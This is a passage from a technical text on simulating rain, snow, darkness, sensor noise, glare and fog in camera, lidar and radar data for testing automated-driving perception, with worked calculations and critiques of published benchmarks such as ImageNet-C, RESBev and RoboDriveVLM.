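Falling rain takes little light out of the image over short distances. If rain of 10 mm/h consists entirely of drops 2 mm across, which fall at about 6.5 m/s, a cubic metre of air holds about 100 drops. Each removes at most about twice the light that hits its cross-section, so β is about 0.0006 per metre and the pedestrian at 30 m keeps 98 percent of the contrast. With 1 mm drops, which fall at about 4 m/s, a cubic metre holds about 1,300 drops and the pedestrian keeps 94 percent. The same rain rate can therefore produce different images, depending on drop size. WMO advises more care with visibility values in rain and snow than in fog.

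Rain is noticeable mainly as streaks. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a 2 mm drop falls 6.5 cm while the car moves 14 cm towards it. A nearby drop leaves a long, blurred streak, and distant drops merge into faint haze. Each drop refracts light from a wide part of the surroundings, including the sky, so the streaks show up mainly against dark objects. The usual shortcut is to draw pale slanted lines in random positions, often all with the same length and angle, and darken the image slightly. The road still looks dry, with no reflections or spray from the vehicle in front.

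A water drop on the lens or windscreen acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, replacing part of the street in the image with a shrunken, upside-down view. This view is blurred because the camera is focused on distant objects. Drops also grow, merge and run until the wiper removes them.

Fursa and colleagues simulate water drops on a camera lens by matching their effect on the detector rather than modelling the optics. The detector finds coloured cones for a racing car. Fursa and colleagues sprayed water on the lens, drove laps, labelled the cones by hand and had five people grade the severity of the drops. The detector's mean average precision fell from 0.793 with a dry lens to 0.587 with heavy drops. They then drew translucent circles at random positions on the dry images and varied a single parameter to find the value at which the score matched that of the real drops.

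The method ties an arbitrary setting to a measured loss of performance, which few image corruptions do. However, the calibration holds only for the detector used to produce it. Another detector may cope with circles but fail on smears, so each new one needs its own wet-lens recordings. Simulated and real drops can also produce equal scores but gaps in detection of different lengths. If the software draws new circles for every frame and hides a pedestrian with a probability of one in four, the chance of hiding them for ten frames in a row is about one in a million, whereas a real drop can easily stay in front of a distant pedestrian that long.

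### Snow

Snowflakes are larger than most raindrops and fall at only about 1 m/s, so from a vehicle moving at 50 km/h they seem to fly at the camera. They block light more than they refract it, and a flake just in front of the lens appears as a large pale blob. Settled snow hides lane markings and kerbs, whitens the background, and covers the pedestrian's hat and shoulders. Snow on the ground also reflects daylight, which makes the whole scene brighter.

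The common model of snow adds white flakes and reduces the contrast of the image, so it simulates only falling snow. A detector can pass that test and still fail on a snow-covered street after the snowfall has stopped. A virtual scene is a better basis for simulating settled snow than recorded frames, because the software has to know which surfaces face upwards.

### Darkness and noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies by chance. A pixel that collects N electrons on average fluctuates by about √N from one exposure to the next. The electronics add read noise, σ, which doesn't depend on the light. The ratio of signal to noise is

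N / √(N + σ²).

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons in daylight has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. The ratio falls to 9 at 100 electrons and to 1.7 at 10 electrons, where little of a dark coat is visible.

A shortcut for simulating low light is to multiply every pixel by a factor below 1. A daylight image dimmed to one hundredth of its brightness still has nearly the signal-to-noise ratio of daylight, apart from rounding. Fursa and colleagues dim their images this way and observed that, at very low light, the simulated objects kept clearer edges than the real ones. They suggest that a better model may need to include blur and the camera's automatic change of sensitivity. In their real recordings from a winter's day, precision fell from 0.639 in late afternoon to 0.010 at night, 20 minutes later, partly because the detector was trained only on daylight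 images.

At night, the light comes from different directions as well as being dimmer. The town car's headlights give a pedestrian at 30 m about a quarter of the light that one at 15 m receives, and the daytime shadows are gone. Darkening the whole image by a single factor reproduces neither effect. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* uses a neural network to redraw daytime photographs as night scenes, with different colours and shadows. The result is more plausible, but the tester can't choose an exact light level, such as 1 lux, and has to check that the network hasn't erased a labelled person.

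For haze at night, *Multi-Knowledge-oriented Nighttime Haze Imaging Enhancer for Vision-driven Intelligent Systems* (2025) combines the effects in one formula, I = J·L·t + A(1 − t) + N, where L lowers the light from the scene and N is noise. The formula adds noise to the finished image. In a real camera the noise arises earlier, and this difference matters more than it seems to.

### Noise before and after the camera's processing

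Most corruption software simulates noise by adding an independent random number to each pixel of a finished image. In a camera, noise enters at the sensor, where each pixel measures only one colour. The image signal processor then changes the noise in several steps.

Reconstructing the missing colours from neighbouring pixels spreads each error, so fine grain becomes coloured blotches. White balance multiplies the red and blue values, along with their noise. A tone curve brightens the dark parts. A typical curve raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, so an error in a pixel at 1 percent of full brightness grows by a factor of 5.6, while the same error at 50 percent shrinks to two thirds of its size. Noise reduction then removes some of the grain along with fine texture, and compression adds small square patterns.

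At night, a car's detector receives images with dark areas that have coarse, coloured noise and little texture. Independent noise of equal strength across the whole image is different, so a detector's response to it is weak evidence of how the detector will respond to real night images. It is better to add photon and read noise to the raw sensor data and then run the camera's own processing. *SynFog* (2024) simulates the camera from end to end and provides raw images for this purpose. If the recording contains only finished images, the tester can approximately undo the tone curve, add the noise and reapply the curve.

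Fog raises the same issue, because J and A in Koschmieder's law are amounts of light and pixel values are not proportional to them. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) calibrated its camera's response to light so that it could apply the law properly. A real camera would also readjust its exposure on entering bright fog, but fog added to a recorded image cannot trigger that adjustment.

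### Motion blur, glare and dirt

Motion blur smears an object over the distance that its image moves during the exposure. If a camera's resolution is such that 1 m at a distance of 30 m covers 33 pixels, a pedestrian at that distance is about 17 pixels wide. With an exposure of 20 milliseconds and the car turning at 20 degrees a second, everything in view smears by about 7 pixels. When the car drives straight ahead at 50 km/h with the same exposure, a pedestrian 30 m away and 3 m to the side smears by only 1 pixel, but a lamp post 10 m away and equally far to the side smears by 8. The usual shortcut is to blur the whole image equally in one direction, which approximates the turn but not the straight drive, where the blur depends on each object's position. Cameras also use longer exposures in the dark, when images are noisier, so blur and noise belong in the same test.

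Glare begins when a light is so strong that the pixels receiving it saturate at white and lose all detail. Reflections between the lens surfaces then spread some of the light over the rest of the image as a pale veil, often with a row of ghost spots. Scratches or grease on the windscreen widen this veil. The camera may shorten its exposure in response to the bright light, which darkens the pedestrian further. Simple models paste a flare onto the image or multiply its brightness. Neither method can recover the sun's true brightness, because the recorded pixel values stop at 255. Fursa and colleagues found the sun flare in a standard software library to be one of its more realistic effects, but they consider correctly placed shadows much harder to add.

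Dirt on the lens cover is too close to be in focus, so even a sharp-edged speck of mud appears as a soft dark patch. A simpler simulation uses an opaque mask with hard edges, and testers usually measure its severity by the share of the view it covers. This share is a poor measure of danger because the mask's position also matters. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel image from the camera above, the pedestrian at 30 m occupies about 0.05 percent of the picture. A patch covering 1 percent could therefore hide a whole group of people if it were at the height of the horizon, but even a 20 percent patch would hide nobody if it covered only sky. The tester should try the same patch at several positions, keeping it fixed for an entire drive each time.

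### ImageNet-C and the standard suite

Most collections of such effects descend from one benchmark for software that names the main object in a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 computed corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called the result ImageNet-C. The corruptions fall into four groups:

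- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from photons) and impulse noise (stray wrong pixels);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test. Networks are not allowed to train on them, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks handle corruptions they haven't seen.

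To combine the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. If E(s,c) is the share of wrong answers for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)].

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The sums are 215 and 350, so the network's corruption error for fog is 215/350, or 61 percent. The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE.

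A low value may only mean that the network already made fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts the clean-image error from the error at every severity. If the clean errors are 24 and 43.5 percent, the example becomes 95/132.5, or 72 percent. On the real benchmark, ResNet-50, a much later network, had an mCE of 76.7 percent against AlexNet's 100, but its relative robustness was hardly different.

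The fog in ImageNet-C comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which generates a random cloud texture. It has no visibility parameter and does not depend on distance. That was reasonable for single photographs without depth maps, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted varied disturbances rather than a weather simulator. It became a problem when others applied the suite to driving.

Later benchmarks, described by Becker and colleagues, applied the five-level scheme to object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The original labels remain usable except under elastic distortion, which shifts the pixels and so matters most for segmentation. Detection benchmarks measure average precision instead of the error rate, and their baseline is usually the same detector's score on clean images instead of AlexNet. RoboBEV then applied the approach to cars with several cameras, whose software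 produces a top-down map of the surroundings.

### How a 2026 paper sets its severities

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, follow the RoboBEV protocol. They propose software that predicts the current map from earlier frames and uses the prediction to repair the map when the cameras deliver bad images. They test it on nuScenes, with both segmentation and 3D detection, at three severities instead of five. Besides deliberate attacks, they use seven natural corruptions:

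| Corruption | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | standard deviation, share of the image's brightness range | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bright | brightness factor | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Dark | brightness factor | 0.85 | 0.325 | 0.3 |
| Fog | density | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Snow | intensity | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Camera crash | black views out of six | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Frame lost | replaced views out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 |

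Publishing the exact values is good practice and shows how uneven the levels are. The second and third levels of darkness are almost the same. At the highest brightness level, every pixel with a value above 116 turns white. The fog density has no stated unit. If it were an extinction coefficient per metre, even the lowest value would mean a visibility of 10 m, so the software presumably multiplies it by a rescaled depth. "Frame lost" replaces a missing view with the picture from another camera, but a real timing fault would more probably leave the previous frame or none.

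Zhuo and colleagues chose the levels so that performance wouldn't fall too far. This suits their aim of comparing repair methods, but it means the scores can't be used to rank the conditions by danger. Lift-Splat-Shoot, an early network of this type, has an intersection over union of 33 percent for vehicles on clean images. Averaged over the three levels, each of the seven corruptions lowers it to between 8 and 11 percent, so fog, a bright image and a dead camera appear about equally harmful. The order also depends on the task. For the newer BEVFormer, darkness is one of the mildest corruptions in segmentation (from 46.7 to 28.1 percent) but the worst of the seven in detection, where the nuScenes detection score falls from 51.8 to 26.7.

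The town car's manufacturer cannot determine from any of these settings whether the pedestrian will be on the list at 30 m in moderate rain. Even with physical units, establishing whether computed corruptions predict performance in real weather requires measurement.

### Signs of a bad image corruption

A tester can find many faults before running the detector, by examining a few sequences of corrupted frames:

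- Fog that ignores distance. Contrast should fall exponentially with distance, so its logarithm plotted against distance should be a straight line with slope −β. A clear sky, blue fog or hard shadows are further warnings.
- Rain over a dry road, or in one camera and not in its neighbour.
- Snow that never settles, however long it falls.
- Drops or dirt that do not persist between frames. The average of a hundred frames from a moving car blurs the street but should leave a stationary drop visible.
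- Noise that is equally strong in bright and dark areas, or a night scene with the shadows of midday.
- Blur that is the same for near and distant objects while the car drives straight ahead.
- A severity without a unit, or one whose levels barely differ.

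## Degrading lidar and radar data

Fog degrades lidar data more than camera images because lidar emits its own light, which has to cross the fog to the pedestrian and back, while the light a camera records crosses it only once. Fog has little effect on radar, which uses radio waves. Each sensor therefore needs its own weather model, and in a joint test all the models have to describe the same weather.

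### The lidar equation

A lidar calculates the distance R from the delay τ of the echo, as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light, but it registers the echo only if this is strong enough. A coat scatters the pulse in all directions, and the receiver catches a share that shrinks with the square of the distance. Fog removes a further fraction α, the extinction coefficient, in every metre out and every metre back. The received power is therefore

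P = C·ρ·exp(−2αR)/R²,

where C stands for the laser and the optics, and ρ for the reflectivity of the coat and the angle at which the beam meets it.

In fog with a visibility of 50 m, α is about 0.06 per metre. For the pedestrian at 30 m, the factor exp(−2αR) is 0.027, so the lidar receives less than 3 percent of the power it would receive in clear air. In clear air, the same pedestrian would return an echo this weak from R·exp(αR) = 181 m.

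| Visibility | Share of the echo left at 30 m | Distance of an equally weak echo in clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.34 | 52 m |
| 100 m | 0.17 | 74 m |
| 50 m | 0.027 | 181 m |
| 30 m | 0.0025 | 600 m |

Increasing a lidar's laser power extends its range much less in fog than in clear air. A lidar that can detect a dark coat at up to 100 m in clear air can detect it only up to 24 m away in fog with 50 m visibility. Quadrupling the laser power doubles the clear-air range to 200 m but extends the range in fog only to 31 m, still short of the 32 m the town car needs from a roof-mounted sensor.

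The equation assumes that the target fills the beam, that the fog is uniform, and that no light scattered by droplets returns to the receiver. A beam that widens by 3 milliradians is 9 cm across at 30 m, so a torso fills it but a forearm may not, and the echo from a target smaller than the beam falls with the fourth power of distance. The tester also has to assume that fog removes as much of the laser's near-infrared light as of visible light. This is reasonable because most fog droplets are much larger than either wavelength, but the result is sensitive to any difference. If α is 10 percent higher at the laser's wavelength, the echo from 30 m loses another 30 percent of its power.

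### Fog that weakens echoes and produces its own

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, apply this equation to recordings from clear days. Their algorithm takes each point of the cloud in turn:

1. It multiplies the recorded intensity by exp(−2αR), which gives the strength of the object's echo in fog.
2. It computes the echo of the fog itself. Droplets all along the beam scatter some light back, and the nearest ones contribute most. However, the transmitter and receiver sit side by side, and they don't share a full view of the scene in the first metre or two. The fog's echo therefore peaks a few metres from the sensor. The integral for this echo has no closed solution, so the program evaluates it numerically every 10 cm.
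3. It compares the two peaks. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays where it was, with a lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves along the beam to the fog's peak. A random factor between ½ and 2 spreads these false points out, because otherwise they would form a perfect circle around the car.

In one example, a solid object stands 30 m away. Its echo is stronger than the echo from thin fog but weaker than the echo from thick fog. In thick fog, the points from an object such as a pedestrian therefore appear close to the car, where they may look like an obstacle.

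The model accounts for a pattern that Hahner and colleagues found in real recordings. On a foggy road with a hill on one side and open land on the other, false points appeared only on the open side, because the hill returned a stronger echo than the fog did.

Some of the algorithm's simplifications can affect test results. It assumes that every surface has the same reflectivity and attributes all differences in recorded intensity to the strength of the laser. The intensity then cancels out in step 3, so a black coat and a reflective vest at the same distance disappear at the same fog density, although on the road the vest would remain detectable in denser fog. For the same reason, nearly all the points on a pedestrian stay or jump together, so the pedestrian disappears more abruptly than in real fog. The published algorithm also never deletes points, whereas a real lidar discards echoes below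 its noise level. A beam that met only sky in the clear recording has no point to alter, so it stays empty in simulated fog, but in real fog it often returns a false point.

The lidar model used for the recordings can be set to report either the strongest echo or the last one. The last echoes contain fewer false points, but the simulation reproduces the strongest echo.

In *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations For Comprehensive Performance Characterization*, Teufel, Volk and colleagues model fog statistically, because a cubic centimetre of it holds about a hundred droplets, too many to trace individually. Their program disturbs each point at distance d with probability 1 − exp(−εd), either deleting it or moving it to within a few metres of the sensor. They chose ε and the other parameters by altering clear-weather point clouds until these resembled recordings from a fog chamber.

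The outcome depends on how resemblance is measured. For a pedestrian at 30 m with 100 points and a visibility of 50 m, the fit based on one measure of similarity leaves about one point in place, and the fit based on the other leaves about four. Both delete most of the rest and move about a fifth of the points towards the sensor. A detector might still recognise a person from four points, but probably not from one. The algorithm of Hahner and colleagues would keep all 100 points or move nearly all of them. So although visibility is a physical quantity, what the lidar receives in "fog with 50 m visibility" also depends on the model the tester chooses.

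Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors with and without simulated fog and tested them on 786 scenes from real dense fog. Training with simulated fog improved car detection for all five. For pedestrians, it raised one detector's average precision from 25.4 to 29.5 percent but lowered another's from 41.9 to 40.7 percent. Gains of this kind suggest that the simulated fog resembles real fog in some useful respect. They don't establish that a detector loses as much performance in simulated fog as in real fog, which a degradation test depends on.

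### Snow and wet roads

Snowflakes are large and sparse enough to simulate individually. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that scatters flakes in a plane around the sensor for each scan line, without letting them overlap. It draws their sizes from a measured distribution that depends on the snowfall rate, usually between 0 and 2.5 mm/h. For each beam, the program calculates which flakes are in the way, how much of the beam each one intercepts, and how much is left for the target. Each flake returns an echo proportional to its reflectivity and its share of the beam, divided by the square of its distance. The program uses the strongest peak in the returned signal as the lidar point.

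Nearby flakes therefore do most of the damage. Take a flake 3 mm across and 5 m away, where the beam is 15 mm wide. It intercepts a fifth of the beam. With a reflectivity of 0.9, against 0.1 for a dark coat at 30 m, its echo is about 80 times as strong as the coat's, and the lidar reports a point 5 m away. At 20 m the same flake returns about as much as the coat. (This flat geometry exaggerates the effect. In a round beam, the flake would cover 4 percent of the area at 5 m and only 0.25 percent at 20 m.)

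Roads are usually wet when it snows. The film of water reflects part of the laser pulse away from the car, so the road's echo can fall below the noise level. Hahner and colleagues calculate this loss from the laws of reflection and refraction. They blend the reflectivities of a dry and a wet road according to how far water fills the 1.2 mm texture of the surface, and delete points that become too weak. In their real recordings, wetness was the main cause of missing road points. A simulation that adds snowflakes over a dry road omits this loss. Camera simulations usually make a similar simplification by drawing rain over dry asphalt.

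"LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection" compares its method with LISA, an earlier program that simulates rain, snow and fog and weakens every point according to its distance. In the paper's own simulation, a beam that hits no snowflake returns unchanged. The researchers trained detectors on each kind of simulated snow and tested them on 1,404 frames from real heavy snowfall. For the best detector, average precision for cars was 39.7 percent without simulation, 39.2 percent with LISA's snow and 41.8 percent with the paper's. Training on simulated fog lowered the figure to 38.2 percent.

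The snowfall rate alone doesn't determine the size of the flakes. Teufel and colleagues point out that the usual size distribution describes melted flakes, and that a real flake is one to five times as wide, depending on how dry the snow is. Its cross-section can therefore vary by a factor of 25. Real snow is also hard to grade. Hahner and colleagues called a frame "heavy" if a filter would remove at least 80 points from a box in front of the car. This threshold is sensible for sorting recordings, but it can't be converted into mm/h.

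### Rain

LISA's treatment of rain begins with a drop-size distribution, which gives the number N(D) of drops of diameter D in a cubic metre. Mie scattering, the exact theory of how a sphere scatters light, then supplies an efficiency Q(D), the ratio of the light that a drop removes to the light that hits its cross-section. Adding up all the drops gives the extinction coefficient:

α = ∫ N(D)·Q(D)·(πD²/4) dD.

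For drops much larger than the wavelength, Q is about 2. The standard Marshall-Palmer distribution, N(D) = 8,000·exp(−4.1·r^−0.21·D) per cubic metre and millimetre of diameter, gives α = 0.0017 per metre for a rain rate r of 12 mm/h and 0.0037 for 40 mm/h. The pedestrian's echo at 30 m keeps 90 percent of its power at the lower rate and 80 percent at the higher. Even heavy rain in the air therefore affects a lidar much less than fog does.

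The program described in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) removes a point if the remaining signal is below the sensor's noise threshold. It also produces false points by placing drops at random along the beam and comparing their echoes with that of the real object. This random sampling is the Monte Carlo part of the method.

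Teufel and colleagues instead split each laser beam into a bundle of rays and trace these through a volume of random raindrops up to 6 mm wide, the largest stable size. If more than 15 percent of a beam's rays hit drops, the program moves the beam's point to the drop with the most hits, provided that drop accounts for over 80 percent of the hits. Otherwise it deletes the point. Points from the other beams lose 10 percent of their intensity because wet surfaces reflect less. An earlier version of the method could only move points, so it produced false echoes but never lost a real one.

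### Missing beams, lost sweeps and misalignment

Even in clear weather, a lidar's laser diodes or detectors can fail, which removes whole lines from the point cloud. Deleting points at random simulates this poorly. With a 32-beam lidar whose beams are 1.3 degrees apart, two or three beams hit a 1.75 m tall pedestrian 30 m away, who spans 3.3 degrees vertically. Losing two adjacent beams can remove the pedestrian from the cloud, while deleting the same share of points at random, about 6 percent, would hardly be noticeable.

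When a lidar sweep is lost, the tester has to decide what the detector receives in its place. If the detector receives nothing, a pedestrian briefly disappears from the list of detected objects. If the software repeats the previous sweep, the pedestrian stays on the list but in an outdated position. For a car approaching at 50 km/h with a 20 Hz lidar, each repeated sweep adds 0.7 m to the pedestrian's apparent distance.

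Misalignment affects the combination of sensors more than any single one. If vibration turns the lidar by 1 degree, a pedestrian 30 m away appears to shift sideways by 0.52 m. In the camera image from the previous section, this is about 17 pixels, the full width of the pedestrian, so the lidar points land on the background next to the person. To simulate this, a test only has to rotate the point cloud and leave the calibration file unchanged.

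*A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (Felix, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that simulates such faults in under 20 milliseconds per sweep. "Phenomenological" means that the software imitates the visible symptoms of a fault without computing their cause. Its four tiers of severity remove roughly 15 to 40 percent of the points, displace points by 1 to 5 cm and narrow the field of view by 10 to 40 degrees. It can also hide compact patches of a sweep and distort the sweep as if the sensor had moved during it. Having values with units is an advantage over a scale from 1 to 5, but the software doesn't model fog density or rain, so no tier corresponds to a type of weather.

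The tests covered programs that build a map from lidar data and locate the sensor in it. This task differs from detecting pedestrians, but one result matters for any lidar test because it shows that a severity calibrated on one lidar can't simply be transferred to another. In an office, one program's position error with a Livox Avia lidar grew from 0.44 m in the lightest tier to 6.2 m in the most extreme. With a Livox Mid-360, which scans in a different pattern, the same program's error remained at about 0.04 m.

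Robo3D, a benchmark from 2023, covers weather, external disturbances and failures inside the sensor, according to *OmniLiDAR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Testers can use it to find out which kind of damage a detector tolerates worst. An average over all the kinds is less useful to the town car's manufacturer, because it ignores how often fog or a failed laser occurs.

### Learned lidar weather

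Anand and colleagues noticed that when snow was simulated from physics alone, the intensities of cars, poles and vegetation were quite different from those in real snowy recordings. They therefore combine a physical model similar to LISA, which removes points and adds false ones, with a neural network that then corrects the intensities using each point's distance, the beam angle and the material's typical reflectance.

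The network learns from 5,000 simulated and 5,000 real sweeps for each kind of weather. The two sets show different places, so no simulated sweep has a real counterpart. Training therefore uses a second network that translates in the opposite direction. It penalizes any change in a sweep that passes through both networks, and any intensity that deviates from a version of the lidar equation. According to Anand and colleagues, detectors trained on the translated sweeps perform comparably to detectors trained on real data.

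Their physical constraint sets α = 1.45·r^0.64, with the rain rate r fixed at 30 mm/h, but α has no stated unit. If the unit is "per kilometre", 46 percent of the echo from the pedestrian at 30 m remains. If it is decibels per kilometre, 84 percent remains, which agrees well with the Marshall-Palmer calculation above. Anyone reusing the formula should establish the unit first. Because the rain rate is fixed, the learned intensities represent only one strength of weather, and the method can't show how performance declines as rain gets heavier.

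OmniLiDAR generates whole sweeps from a short text prompt. One model covers eight conditions, including bad weather, lidars with fewer beams, and sensors on drones and four-legged robots. Liu and colleagues produced its weather examples with physical simulation, so the fog it generates can't be expected to be more realistic than the simulated fog. A prompt for "falling snow and low visibility" also gives no values for snowfall rate or visibility. A test with a pass mark needs both values, though training data may not.

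### Radar

Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, several hundred times the diameter of a typical fog droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and scatter the waves more. Radar also uses the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. As the list of conditions for the town car showed, water or dirt on the radar's cover can interfere with it, and reflecting walls can produce ghost objects.

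Few models of these weaknesses exist. Teufel and colleagues mention a simulation of radar range at different rain rates, but object that such theoretical models have not been validated against real data.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that share what they perceive with each other. It uses the CARLA simulator, where bad weather changes the camera images but does not affect lidar or radar. Its benchmark, Adver-City-R, uses LISA to add fog and rain of 12 and 40 mm/h to the lidar data. It leaves the radar data unchanged because studies report negligible effects of fog and rain on radar, and because an unvalidated model might introduce errors. Yazgan and colleagues trained all the systems on clear weather only. The table gives average precision in percent for scenes with sparse traffic.

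| Sensors | Clear | Heavy rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | 67.4 | 65.3 | 33.0 |
| Radar and camera | 60.6 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Lidar only | 69.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 |
| Lidar and radar | 72.5 | 72.2 | 63.1 |

Rain lowers the lidar systems' scores only slightly, while fog halves them, as the lidar equation predicts. The system with radar and camera scores slightly higher in fog than in clear air. Its radar data are identical in both conditions, so this result mainly shows that the system relies on radar, or that the simulated fog barely affects its camera data, and doesn't measure how well radar works in fog.

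Leaving radar unchanged is defensible, and probably better than inventing a degradation. But it favours every system that includes radar, and the advantage grows as the simulated weather gets worse. It can also hide a system's overreliance on radar, because the test never includes a wet radar cover or a ghost target caused by reflections. Yazgan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model such reflections or the noise of particular sensors.

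In the same paper's real recordings from trucks, simply adding radar to lidar lowered the score in fog from 25.8 to 24.5 percent, whereas in the simulated fog it had raised the score from 36.0 to 63.1. The real score rose to 33.8 only with additional processing, which uses the Doppler measurements to direct the network's attention and combines several sweeps. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they differ in network, traffic and number of vehicles, and the real foggy scenes are all from highways. Even so, the simulated benefit of adding radar without this processing looks too large.

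A tester can limit this bias by running the test twice, once with intact radar and once with a pessimistic version. The radar echo from a small target weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a film of water that halves the echo's power reduces the detection range to 84 percent of its original value. If the town car passes both runs, the missing radar model makes little difference to the verdict. If it passes only with intact radar, the manufacturer needs to take measurements with a wet sensor.

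### The same weather for every sensor

The same bias arises when two sensors both get bad weather, but not the same bad weather. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, test driving software built on a vision-language model, a network that processes images together with text. It predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. They corrupt the camera images and lidar clouds of nuScenes at three levels, which they call easy, mid and hard:

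| Condition | Camera setting | Lidar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | library severity 1, 3, 5 | snowfall rate 0.20, 1.5625, 7.29 |
| Rain | density of the rain layer 0.01, 0.10, 0.20 | rainfall rate 0.20, 1.5625, 7.29 |
| Fog | library severity 1, 3, 5, with a grey mask of 10, 30, 50 percent | 0.005, 0.02, 0.06 |

The camera and the lidar both get snow labeled "hard", but the two levels share only that label. The camera's snow comes from an image library with an arbitrary scale, while the lidar's comes from LISA, which uses a physical rate, presumably in mm/h, although Liao and colleagues give no unit. At the hard level, this rate is almost three times the top of the usual range in the snowfall simulation of Hahner and colleagues.

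Liao and colleagues describe the lidar fog values as visibility, but at a visibility of 0.06 m a driver could not see the car's own bonnet. The values match the extinction coefficients that Hahner and colleagues used, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 m. In the camera image, a 50 percent grey mask halves the contrast at every distance. For the pedestrian at 30 m, the mask alone has the same effect as fog with a visibility of 130 m, and the library's fog adds an unknown amount.

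Labels aren't consistent between benchmarks either. If the rates are in mm/h, the "hard" rain here (7.29) is moderate in BSI's classes, and the "light" rain of Yazgan and colleagues (12) is heavy.

Such a mismatch can change the result of a fusion test. Suppose the camera gets fog with 50 m visibility and the lidar gets fog with 150 m. The lidar's echo from the pedestrian at 30 m is then 11 times as strong as it should be. The combined system may pass only because the lidar detects the pedestrian, although on the road both sensors would lose the pedestrian together. With the values reversed, the test would report a failure that would not occur on the road.

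In fog, the camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM had an average error of 0.62 m from the recorded path, up from 0.43 m. With lidar and radar added, the error rose only from 0.39 to 0.41 m. Liao and colleagues regard results like these as confirmation of their fusion method, and they may be right. But the fog simulated for the lidar may have been milder than the camera's, and they describe no corruption of the radar data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the error rose less because of the fusion method or because the lidar and radar data were less degraded.

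A tester can keep the sensors' data consistent by defining the weather once, in physical units, and deriving every sensor's degradation from it. For fog, the tester sets a visibility, calculates the extinction coefficient from it, and uses that coefficient in both the camera formula and the lidar equation. If the fog drifts in banks, the banks should be in the same places for both sensors. The rain rate and drop sizes should also be the same. Only the drops on the sensors' covers should differ, because water splashes the camera and the lidar differently.

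A tester can check simulated fog in lidar data much as they check contrast in foggy camera images. For points that have stayed in place, the logarithm of the ratio of foggy to clear intensity should fall with distance at a slope of −2α, twice the camera check's slope of −β. The fog program of Hahner and colleagues stretches the intensities after simulating the fog, to imitate the sensor's automatic gain, so the tester has to make this comparison before that step.

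## Building a degraded scene with rendering and generative models

Altering a recording works as long as the test covers only what the car perceives, not how it responds. Once the car brakes, the recorded frames no longer match its position. Suppose the town car detects the pedestrian 30 m away and immediately brakes at 5 m/s². Two seconds later it should be 12 m from the pedestrian, but the recording comes from a car that kept driving at 50 km/h, so the frames show the pedestrian 2 m away.

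Weather can also change the scene itself. Snow settles, floodwater hides the kerb, and a wet road at night reflects oncoming headlights. Adding flakes or haze to a recorded frame can't reproduce these changes.

The tester has to build the scene. A game engine can render it from a hand-made 3D model, software can reconstruct it from a recorded drive, or a generative model can produce it from a prompt and some guidance.

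| | Game engine | Reconstructed drive | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester controls | road users, light, weather, the car's path | weather, and a path close to the recorded one | weather by text; in some models also layout and path |
| Typical errors | lidar and radar ignore the weather; simplified shapes | distorted moving objects; shadows from the original day | objects vanish, move or appear; severity has no unit |
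| Labels come from | the engine's own list of objects | annotations of the original drive | original annotations, or the layout given to the model |

### Game engines

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which stores the street as a 3D model and renders it from the car's position. The labels come from the same model. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists a depth camera, which gives the distance of every pixel, and a camera and a lidar that report the class of what they detect. The virtual camera can also adapt its exposure to the brightness of the scene.

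By default, however, CARLA's weather does not affect lidar, because the simulated lidar only traces a straight line for each pulse to the surface it hits. *Beam Prediction Based on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these lines do not interact with particles in the air. Other simulators may have the same limitation. In *Fog and Volumetrics Do Not Affect LiDAR Sensor*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of the robot simulator Isaac Sim 4.2.0 reports that even extreme fog changed the camera images but not the point cloud. A single forum post is weak evidence, but any tester can repeat the check in a few minutes.

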